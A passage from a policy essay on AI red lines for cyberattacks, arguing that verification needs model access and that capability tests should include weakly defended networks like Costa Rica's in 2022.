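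Neither use removes the need for access to the models. Participants at The Future Society's meeting thought that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical verification, and strongly supported independent testing before release. But a government that secretly builds an AI cyber weapon will not submit it for testing, so a rule about actual attacks may be the only one that outsiders can apply to it.

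The choice of test networks would matter as much as the pass mark. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* refers to attacks on "hardened" critical infrastructure. A model might fail every time against a well-defended American power company and still be able to disable a small country's finance ministry. If negotiators want the limit to protect countries like Costa Rica, some of the test networks should be about as well defended as Costa Rica's were in 2022.
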